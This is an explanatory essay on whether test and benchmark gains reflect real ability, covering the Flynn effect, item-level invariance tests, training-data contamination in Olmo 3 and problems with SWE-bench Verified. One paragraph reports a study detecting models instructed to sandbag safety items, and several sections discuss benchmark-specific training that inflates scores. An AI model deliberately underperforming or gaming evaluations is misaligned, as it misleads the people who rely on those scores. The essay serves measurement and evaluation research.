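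To test this, they compared pass rates on the 36 problems of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. The older data covered 2,256 young people in the United Kingdom, born around 1940 and tested around 1961. They were air force recruits, applicants for telephone engineering jobs and trainee teachers. The newer data covered 1,611 students born around 1990, in five samples from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and South Africa. The average pass rates were close, at 60% and 63%, so the comparison is mainly about which problems people solved rather than how many.

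Matrix problems are harder when they have more rules and when their parts are more dissimilar. Both features strongly predicted pass rates in both generations, but only dissimilarity predicted how much the later generation gained on each problem. The gain had a correlation of 0.60 with dissimilarity after controlling for the number of rules, and −0.10 with the number of rules after controlling for dissimilarity. If the later generation had simply become better at reasoning, problems with many rules should have become easier along with the rest.

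The groups also differed in country, sex and occupation, any of which could have affected which problems they solved. Fox and Mitchum found the same pattern in each of the five newer samples, so the pattern is unlikely to come from something peculiar to one of them. But all five comparisons use the same British data, so anything unusual about those recruits and applicants would affect every comparison.

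The old data also contained only pass rates, so Fox and Mitchum couldn't compare individuals with equal scores. For a second study, they used the answers that 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 people with an average age of 19 gave to 32 of the problems. They classified the wrong answers as well as the right ones, since a wrong answer can still follow some of a problem's rules. Among people with the same total score, the older ones had inferred more rules, so the same score meant different things in the two generations.

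Ageing is an obvious alternative explanation for that result. Fox and Mitchum reply that it cannot explain their first study, in which both generations were about 20 when tested. Each study makes up for the other's main weaknesses reasonably well, though neither would be convincing alone.

Some problems on Raven's matrices became much easier than others, so the rise in scores does not measure any rise in general ability.

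### Invariance among retested people

Armstrong and Woodley argue that the Flynn effect is directly analogous to the gains people make when they retake a test. They classified tests by how much their problems depend on rules, and found a correlation of about 0.60 between that classification and the size of the Flynn effect. But with only 14 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.86. This kind of correlation also has the same weaknesses as the method of correlated vectors. The analogy is plausible but needs direct evidence from people who have been retested.

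Two studies of retesting reached different results. In 2005, Charlie Reeve and Holly Lam reported that scores rose when people repeatedly took the same ability tests in a research setting, but that the tests remained invariant and estimates of general ability stayed stable. In 2007, Filip Lievens, Reeve and Eric Heggestad studied 941 candidates who took a cognitive test in a real selection process. They found no bias on the first attempt. On the second, scores depended less on general ability and more on memory, and they no longer predicted the outcome the test was meant to predict.

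The most likely reason for the difference is what people did between the tests. Volunteers in a study have little reason to prepare for the next session. Candidates who retake a selection test usually want a better result, and they have time to study the kinds of question they met before. They are also a selected group, because people who did well the first time don't need to return. The studies also used different tests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of preparation. AI developers are more like the candidates than the volunteers, because they know which benchmarks people will compare and have strong incentives to do well on them.

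How people solve the problems can also change. In *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?*, an eye-tracking study of 35 people by Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg, changes in strategy accounted for a third of the variance in score gains. Once the researchers removed the part of the gain linked to strategy, the remaining gain was no longer statistically significant. With so few people, that doesn't show it was zero, but it does suggest that an intercept could rise because people learn where to look.

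### Differential item functioning

Researchers can also check invariance one item at a time. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if it is easier for one group than for another of equal latent ability.

A test-taker with ability θ = 0 has a 50% chance of correctly answering an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. If training lowers the item's difficulty to −1 for that test-taker, the probability rises to σ(0 − (−1)) = σ(1), or 73%, with no change in ability. If ability rises to 1 instead and the difficulty stays at 0, the probability is also σ(1). Results on this item alone can't distinguish the two explanations, but results on other items can. The table adds two items with the same discrimination.

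| Item | Before | Training makes only item 1 easier | Ability rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (b = 0) | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 (b = 1) | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| 3 (b = −1) | 73% | 73% | 88% |

A shift in difficulty is called uniform DIF because it is the same at every level of ability. Memorization should produce a different pattern, in which the advantage depends on ability. The three-parameter IRT model can represent this by adding a minimum success rate, c:

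P = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

The parameter c normally represents lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Suppose half the models in a trained group have memorized item 1 and always answer it correctly, while the other half are unaffected. For the group, c is 0.5. At θ = 0 the group succeeds 75% of the time, almost the same as the 73% that would result from lowering the difficulty to −1. At θ = −3 the gap is much larger, with success rates of 52% with memorization and 12% with the lower difficulty, compared with 5% with no training.

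Weak models may therefore help separate memorization from task skill, which comparing average scores cannot do. For this to work, the trained group would have to include enough weak models, and memorization would have to be about as common among them as among strong ones. If larger models memorize more, the two patterns would be harder to tell apart.

DIF alone doesn't show that an item is unfair. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 questions in American school assessments of English and mathematics. Many of the words associated with DIF came from small topic areas that the test designers had deliberately included. A group that had studied one of those topics more would find its questions easier, but the questions would still belong in the test. Similarly, a benchmark item that is unusually easy for one developer's models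 may test something those models have legitimately learned.

### How to run the test on AI models

A DIF test for benchmark training would have five steps.

1. Collect each model's result on each item. Average scores are not enough.
2. Divide the models into groups by their exposure to training for the benchmark. If developers don't disclose this, release dates are a rough substitute, since a model that finished training before a benchmark existed can't have learned its items from it.
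3. Choose anchor items, which are items that the training is believed not to have affected, and estimate every model's ability from those items alone.
4. Estimate the difficulty of each remaining item separately for each group, and divide the difference by its standard error.
5. Correct for the number of items. Among 1,000 unaffected items, a test at the 5% level would flag about 50 by chance.

A regression can combine the last steps. With G = 1 for trained models and G = 0 for the rest,

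log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG.

If β₂ is positive and β₃ is zero, the item is easier for trained models by the same amount at every ability level. If β₃ is not zero, the advantage depends on ability. Fox and Mitchum used a related regression in reverse, predicting which generation a person belonged to from their total score and their answer to one problem.

The choice of anchors determines what kind of gain the test can detect. If the anchors are unpublished items from the same benchmark, task skill raises scores on them too, so the test counts it as ability and can detect only memorization of the published items. If the anchors come from other benchmarks, the test can also detect task skill, but those benchmarks may depend on a somewhat different ability. The FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI has withheld from OpenAI are natural anchors of the first kind, though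 Tier 4 has only 20 of them.

Anchors whose difficulty changed with training can reverse the result. Suppose training makes every anchor one unit easier and leaves the other items unchanged. The analysis will overestimate the trained models' ability by one unit. The unchanged items will then appear harder for trained models, because those models do worse on them than their estimated ability predicts. No statistical check can rule this out, because item responses can only be used to estimate how difficulties changed relative to each other. The researcher needs outside knowledge of what the models trained on.

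*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested one method of choosing anchors on simulated data, where the researchers knew which prompts had DIF. The simulation had 61 model configurations and 315 prompts, and the method selected 40 of the prompts as anchors. As the share of prompts with DIF increased, more of the selected anchors were bad, partly because there were fewer good ones to choose from. Benchmark training could be an extreme case, since it may affect most of a benchmark's items at once.

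The number of models also limits precision. Even if researchers knew every model's ability exactly, the standard error of an item's difficulty in a group of n independent models would be at least 2/√n when a = 1. For the difference between two groups of that size, it would be at least 2.8/√n, which is 0.4 with 50 models in each group and 0.9 with 10. A one-unit drop in difficulty, enough to raise success from 50% to 73%, would be hard to distinguish from chance with 10 models per group. With 50, it could still fail to reach significance after correction for testing many items.

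Real models are far from independent. Sühr and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking hosted by Hugging Face, listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few pretrained ones. A hundred fine-tuned versions of the same model may provide little more information than a handful of separately trained models. It is also unclear what population a sample of models should represent. For a school test, the population might be all 15-year-olds in a country. Language models have no similarly defined population, and findings from last year's models may not apply to this year's.

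Developers also train on much of the same public text. If every model has seen an item, there is no unexposed group, and the item appears easy for everyone. Researchers can group models by release date, so that some older models can't have seen the item, but newer models differ in many other ways, such as how long they can reason before answering. Items that benefit from long reasoning would then show DIF even if no model had trained on them. Researchers could follow Fox and Mitchum and predict in advance which items should change most. For example, if training exposure is the cause, items that appeared on many websites should have shifted more than similar items that appeared on few.

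### Human tests given to language models

Most invariance studies of language models examine whether human tests measure the same thing in models as in people. Sühr and colleagues compared human and GPT-4 responses to a personality questionnaire item on which respondents rate how inventive they are. Among 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the trait explained about 6%. The item's loadings on the other four personality traits were also below 0.3 in GPT-4.

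That comparison treats repeated runs of one model as if they were different people. The runs differ only because the model chooses its words partly at random, so there is little reason to expect them to vary the way human personalities do. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. Their result is evidence against using the questionnaire's human scoring to interpret GPT-4's answers, but it would be weaker evidence about differences between models.

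Loadings can also differ between models. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), researchers had language models answer a 44-item personality questionnaire as particular people, using those people's demographic details. When they compared pairs of models, 16 to 22 of the 44 items had significantly different loadings, depending on the pair. Metric invariance failed even though all the models were imitating people from the same kind of information.

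On ability tests, the equivalent problem is that an item's difficulty can differ between people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) cites a study in which ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national examination in Brazil. In another case, the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.90 units, on a scale where the items ranged from −2 to 2. Errors this large make it unsafe to assume that a model and a student with the same exam score have the same ability.

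Writing a new test for models removes some of these problems. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. Five factors emerged, with nearly the same loadings in each half of the data. But the models' self-descriptions correlated with human ratings of their behaviour at only 0.09 on average. The questionnaire measured something stable that had little to do with the behaviour it described. Invariance is necessary for a fair comparison, but it doesn't establish that a test measures the right thing.

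### Item response studies of benchmarks

The largest DIF analysis of an AI benchmark concerns translation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters the same questions in several languages, using translations of GSM (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions in many subjects). For each language, they used as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. They then checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than its English version, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty.

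On average, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the MMLU items showed significant DIF. Swahili had the highest rate on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on mathematics, at 63%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty.

This shows that DIF methods can find large effects with about 100 models. Detecting benchmark training is harder, however, because it would require comparing different models, whereas Dhar and colleagues had the same models answer both versions of each item. Their anchors also came from the same responses they were testing. If a translation made nearly every item harder by the same amount, the anchors would shift too, and the change would look like part of the language's overall difficulty.

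Other researchers have used IRT to look for individual models with unexpected results. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, analysed the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items. To limit the problem of near-identical models, they selected the models so that no two had a correlation of 0.8 or more between their patterns of right and wrong answers. They then fitted a four-parameter model,

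P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)),

where d is the success rate that even an arbitrarily strong model would approach. For most items, d should be close to 1. But if the benchmark's official answer is wrong, stronger models should agree with it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the items that the second version explained better. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabelled, according to reference judgements that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models.

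Mislabelled items are particularly useful for detecting benchmark-specific training, because a more able model should reject the wrong answer, while a model that has learned the benchmark's labels should give it. Land and Bikel found one outlier, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B. Developers use reward models to score other models' answers during training. This one agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models.

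A gain in general ability can't plausibly explain that result. Land and Bikel suggest that the benchmark items may have entered the model's training data by accident, or that its developers may have adapted it too closely to public benchmarks. They say response data alone can't distinguish the two. The method also requires a benchmark with enough errors, so it would be of little use on one that had been carefully corrected.

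Person-fit statistics can reveal anomalies without relying on wrong labels. They measure how improbable a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given their estimated ability. For example, a model that solves very hard items but misses many easy ones would fit poorly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied these statistics to models told to sandbag, or deliberately perform worse, on some items. Using IRT models fitted to 192 language models and 5,255 safety items, the researchers caught at least 80% of these cases. Memorization of scattered hard items should also produce unusual patterns, but the sandbagging experiment doesn't show how often the statistics would detect it. Task training that helps evenly across a benchmark could leave the pattern looking normal.

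*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a way to find items that favour particular models without dividing the models into groups beforehand. The method places models and items on one map, where a model is more likely to answer a nearby item correctly than a distant one, after allowing for the model's overall performance and the item's difficulty. A cluster of models close to one benchmark's items would be worth investigating, but the map can't show whether the cause is contamination, task training or a legitimate speciality.

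IRT scores for AI models usually assume invariance. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), for example, estimates a model's ability while treating each item's difficulty and discrimination as fixed. If the model's developer has trained it on similar items, the method will count at least part of the resulting gain as ability. The same applies to any capability score that uses one set of item or benchmark parameters for every model.

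Sühr and colleagues explain why the assumption of invariance is doubtful for MMLU. The benchmark has 1,763 law questions and only 303 chemistry questions, so fine-tuning a model on law could raise its average score considerably without making it more intelligent in general. They conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance between models with different fine-tuning. They argue this from the benchmark's design and did not test it on trained and untrained models.

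No published study appears to have tested measurement invariance across groups of models with different amounts of benchmark training. Researchers could do so without waiting for developers to disclose their data, by running the two-copy experiment described earlier on 50 separately pretrained open models. The trained and control copies would have had the same earlier exposure to the items, and the researchers would know which copies had received the training, information that existing comparisons lack. They would still need anchors that the training did not affect, and results from small open models might not apply to the largest commercial ones.

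## Checking gains against a second test: schools, Olmo 3 and coding benchmarks

The methods in the previous two sections need many test-takers or a whole set of tests. A control test, which educators call an audit test, needs much less. Researchers choose a second test of the same ability, one that nobody trained for, and compare the gains on the two. If the whole gain on the target test came from ability, the gain equation predicts, apart from error, that

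gain on control = gain on target × (loading of control / loading of target).

If the two tests load equally on general ability, a general improvement that raises the target score by 20 points should also raise the control score by 20. If the control score stays flat, the training was probably narrow. If it rises by 5 points, about a quarter of the target's gain looks general. This reasoning fails if the control can't detect a change in ability or if something other than ability has changed its score.

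### Score gains in American schools

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-grade pupils in a large, poor urban school district that published every school's results. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test, labelled Test C in the paper, until 1986 and then switched to a similar one, Test B. Both tests report scores as grade equivalents, in years and months of schooling, and the national median for their grade was 3.7.

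The median school's mathematics score was 4.25 in the last year of Test C, fell to 3.7 in the first year of Test B, and rose back to about 4.3 by 1990. That year the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median was 3.83, about four months below the median on the same test four years earlier.

So the gains on Test B did not appear on Test C. Converted to more recent national norms, the 1990 Test C score was 3.7, the same as the first Test B score. The two scales aren't interchangeable, so the exact match means little, but similar scores are roughly what one would expect if the pupils' mathematics had stayed the same while schools learned to prepare for Test B. Preparation for Test C had presumably inflated the 1986 score in the same way.

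To check whether pupils had made less effort on Test C because it didn't count, Koretz and his co-authors gave another sample a parallel form of Test B, with different questions but the same design. This form didn't count either, yet the median in mathematics was 4.8, against 4.9 on the official test. Pupils had taken the official test a few weeks before, so practice may have hidden some loss of effort, but probably not enough to explain a gap of six months or more between Tests B and C. The results also show that the pupils hadn't just learned particular questions. Their preparation helped them with new questions built like those of Test B, but much less with another multiple-choice test of the same subject.

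Results in reading were less clear. Scores on Test C fell by four months between 1986 and 1990, but scores on Test B had hardly risen since its introduction, and pupils who took both tests in 1990 had the same median grade equivalent on each.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the study does not name the district or the tests. The objection is fair, because no outsider can check how well Test C matched what the schools were teaching. Koretz and colleagues explain that they had promised confidentiality, and that another district pulled out weeks before testing because of the political risk.

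Later studies used tests that anyone can look up. In Texas, results on the state test, the TAAS, decided whether pupils could graduate and affected how the state judged teachers. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS gains with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for pupils or schools. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for the other groups. Pupils across the country made similar gains on NAEP, so even the NAEP rise is hard to credit to the Texas programme.

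In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, far more than the country as a whole. The TAAS gains were larger still, so they were probably inflated, but Texan children also seem to have become better at mathematics. Klein and his co-authors cite evidence that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities from NAEP, which may account for some of the gain on that test.

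The same researchers gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. The correlation between TAAS mathematics and another mathematics test was 0.46 among individual pupils but 0.02 among school averages. School averages on the researchers' own three tests had correlations of 0.71 to 0.88 with each other. With 20 schools, the 95% confidence interval around 0.02 runs from about −0.43 to 0.46, so some relationship may exist. A likely explanation is that schools decide how much to prepare pupils for the state test, so a school's average partly measures its preparation. AI developers make the same kind of decision for their models. If the analogy holds, a benchmark may be more misleading for comparing models from different developers than for comparing two models that one developer trained in the same way.

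### Reallocation, coaching and audit items

A rise on the target can come from several kinds of preparation, and a flat control doesn't show which. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe a test as a collection of performance elements, meaning anything that affects either the score or the conclusion people draw from it. An element's test weight is the sensitivity of the score to performance on that element. If ζ is the score and πᵢ is performance on element i, then

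test weight of i = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ.

Its inference weight is how much it matters to the ability people want to know about. Nobody can state inference weights exactly, but made-up ones can show how a score becomes inflated. Suppose a mathematics test gives algebra a weight of 0.6, geometry 0.2 and familiarity with the question format 0.2. The people who use the scores care equally about algebra and geometry and don't care about the format, so the inference weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying each change by its weight and adding the results gives the last two columns.

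| Preparation | Algebra | Geometry | Format | Change in score | Change in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better teaching | +5 | +5 | 0 | +4 | +5 |
| Reallocation | +8 | −4 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| Coaching | 0 | 0 | +20 | +4 | 0 |

Reallocation shifts teaching time towards the content the test emphasizes. If the test emphasizes algebra, pupils learn more algebra and their results on algebra questions are accurate, but their total score overstates their knowledge of mathematics. Coaching focuses on details of the test that don't matter to the people who use the scores, and it makes even the algebra results misleading. For example, one preparation book told students in Massachusetts to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions on Pythagoras's theorem generally have whole-number answers. A student who memorizes those ratios can answer the questions without understanding the theorem.

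Separate audit tests have drawbacks. NAEP covers only three grades and does not run every year, pupils have little reason to try hard on it, and its scale differs from those of the state tests. Koretz and Béguin therefore propose putting audit items inside the high-stakes test. Content audit items would cover material the test usually leaves out, and style audit items would present the usual material in an unfamiliar form.

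Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, describe audit items such as a Pythagoras question that allows a calculator and has no whole-number answer. They tried audit items in New York, where eighth-grade mathematics scores had risen nearly seven times as much on the state test as on NAEP. In many of the trials, the gap between pupils' performance on ordinary and audit items varied with signs of test preparation, such as whether a pupil had scored just below the proficiency mark the year before. Several other trials found no such relationship, but two of the three studies could give each pupil only a few audit items. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) extends the framework behind this work, which Koretz developed with Laura Hamilton, to the many kinds of score that states now derive from tests.

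AI benchmarks could include audit items too. A benchmark made of bug reports might also present some of its bugs as error messages to check for coaching, and include some programming tasks other than fixing bugs to check for reallocation.

### Near-copies of test items in Olmo 3's training data

Researchers studying schools have to infer how students were prepared for a test. With an open language model, they can search the training data and also do the training themselves. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did both with Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data.

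They were looking for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same underlying problem as a test item in different words. A model that learns to solve the example can then solve the item. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo's data contained a function that does the same thing but has different names and structure. Developers usually remove contamination by searching for shared strings of text, which would miss this pair.

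The researchers took a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, they took candidate duplicates from the closest 0.1% of texts. They used a language model to judge whether each pair was a true duplicate, and a stronger model to check the pairs the first model flagged.

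Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. When the researchers applied the filters that developers have published, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed this error.

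Spiesberger and his co-authors call their prevalence figures lower bounds because the search covered little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. The CodeForces figure of 76% is less certain to be a lower bound, because the first judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates among pairs that people had labelled. At that rate, if its errors were independent, it would accept at least one of 100 non-duplicate candidates more than 99% of the time. The 76% therefore depends on how many of these errors the second model caught. The MBPP result is safer because about 40% of the candidates for a typical item were duplicates.

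### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, the researchers split each of three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, the seen items. The training examples included worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested Olmo on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark. If Olmo improved only on the seen items, that would suggest memorization. The researchers call improvement on both halves but not on the control "shallow generalization".

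MuSR tests multi-step reasoning about stories, and its control was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. ZebraLogic's control was ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. MBPP's control was HumanEval, another set of short Python problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark and training | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
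| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (three versions) | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, most altered duplicates | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
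| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, training on 125 items raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves and left the control score unchanged. Memory of particular items can't explain the gain on the unseen half. Olmo must have learned something that applies to MuSR stories in general, but it didn't help on TrueDetective.

TrueDetective was a poor control, however, because Olmo scored barely above the 24% or so expected from random guessing. The three-parameter IRT model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With a minimum success rate of 0.24 and a discrimination of 1, a score of 28.3% puts Olmo 2.8 units below the difficulty of a typical item. If guessing on MuSR is ignored, the rise there from 66% to 87% corresponds to a gain of about 1.2 units of ability. A general gain of that size would have raised the TrueDetective score to roughly 37%. None of the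 four runs exceeded 30%, which counts against a general gain that large. But a general gain of half a unit would have raised the score by less than 3 points, which is smaller than the standard error of each score.

A control that is too easy has the same problem, because scores near the maximum barely rise as ability improves. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance, and it would make sense to also require scores well below the maximum.

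The ZebraLogic results are harder to interpret. Exact duplicates helped on both halves, but none of the semantic duplicates helped much, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. The researchers suggest that shuffling, substituting and paraphrasing together made the examples too different from the real puzzles. Many of the "unseen" items had also been in Olmo's earlier training data. A flat score on science questions is also weak evidence about logic puzzles, because a model could become much better at deduction without learning any science.

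MBPP is the exception. Training on semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger rise than on the unseen half of MBPP. Both benchmarks ask for short Python functions, so this is near transfer, but the training did teach something beyond MBPP. Training on exact duplicates produced a large gain on seen MBPP items, very little on unseen ones and a lower score on HumanEval. Perhaps varied versions of a problem teach Olmo a method it can reuse, while exact copies lead it to memorize the answer. The MuSR results don't fit that explanation, since exact copies there helped as much on the unseen half as on the seen half.

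The researchers also tried training on texts whose embeddings were close to those of the benchmark items but which were not duplicates. This barely changed MuSR and MBPP scores and lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic, so a shared topic doesn't seem to be enough to raise scores. The comparison is weak for MuSR because the closest texts in the corpus reached a similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match, and none resembled a MuSR problem.

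### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Duplicates make up only part of real training data, so the researchers ran a more realistic test. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts are duplicates of a given MBPP item, then about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate it. To apply this rate to MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen items. A clean run used the original 10,000 examples.

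After ten passes through the data, the run with duplicates beat the clean run on unseen items by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The Olmo result is the least reliable. Its two runs scored the same after five passes, and more than half of the final gap came from the clean run's later drop from 57.4% to 51.0%. On TrueDetective, Olmo stayed flat, but the Qwen3 run with duplicates improved modestly, so its gain may not have been entirely shallow.

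The rate is realistic for MBPP, whose problems are common programming exercises. But the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's later training data or in their sample of its pretraining data. The experiment also gave each of the 125 items four duplicates, so duplicates of a single benchmark made up 5% of the training set. It therefore shows what could happen to a benchmark that resembles the training data as closely as MBPP does, but it doesn't show that Olmo's published MuSR score is 10 points too high.

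### Models trained for SWE-bench

The same question applies to coding benchmarks, which test models that people use for work. Each SWE-bench task gives the model a real bug report or feature request from an open-source project, and the model has to change the code to resolve it. The change counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks checked by software engineers, became the standard measure of coding ability.

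Several groups have fine-tuned open models on trajectories, which are records of an AI agent working through such tasks step by step. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested whether seven of these models had improved at anything else. They chose controls very close to the target. Django, a framework for building websites, accounts for 46% of SWE-bench Verified, so they built three new tasks from Django's code:

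- write the body of a function from its description (generation);
- write the second half of a function from the first half (completion);
- find and correct a broken function, given the error output (repair).

Each task had 359 test items, and an answer counted as correct if it passed Django's own tests. The researchers added 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles, as a more distant control. The table shows each model's change in percentage points from the model it was built on.

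| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
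| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Of the 28 control results, 18 fell and 10 rose. Some of the largest falls came from models that stopped following instructions about answer format, but most models kept to the required format and still didn't improve.

Generation is a partial exception, since six of the seven models improved on it. Each rise was small compared with the standard error of a single score, about 2.5 points. The first four models also share a starting model, so if that model's generation score was slightly low by chance, all four would appear to have improved. Weak transfer to generation is possible, but these results can't confirm it.

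Shibaev and his co-authors also fine-tuned two models themselves, separately on each Django task. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained for, by 5 to 23 points. Of their 18 scores on other tasks, 13 fell and 5 rose.

The study's main weakness is that its controls gave each model one attempt, without tools. On SWE-bench, the models work as agents that search through a project, run commands and revise their changes. The training may well have taught them to do that, which the controls would not show. Before this training, the 32-billion-parameter model behind the first four rows scored only 7% on SWE-bench but 64% on generation, which suggests that it could write code but had not learned to work as an agent. A control that kept the tools but changed the projects or the programming language would be a fairer test of whether the new skill transfers.

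The paper's title is too broad for these experiments, which cover small open models fine-tuned with fairly little compute. The experiments do provide good support for the paper's narrower claim that a 30-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is poor evidence of a gain on other coding tasks, even in the same codebase.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, giving two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

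One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description didn't specify, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features it didn't mention. These faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

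The other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced exact details of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out the whole correction for one task from only its ID number.

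Faulty tests can make contamination a larger advantage than it would be on a sound benchmark. When the tests require something that the task doesn't mention, a capable model that has never seen the solution fails, while a model that has memorized it passes.

Some of the tests were also too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests and applied them to 11,041 solutions that the original tests had accepted from 30 leading agents. The stricter tests rejected 19.78% of these solutions. The top agent fell from first to fifth place, as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. A leaderboard position may therefore depend partly on which errors the tests miss.

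OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from other projects. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI had withdrawn that advice too by July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. The company's automated review found 27.4% of tasks broken, and its human reviewers found 34.1%.

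The best score on Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, a model can't reach 80.3% without passing some broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of those passes, but they were the main fault in only 4% to 9% of tasks. The other passes must have come from tasks with unstated or misleading requirements, where a model has to guess well or remember the answer.

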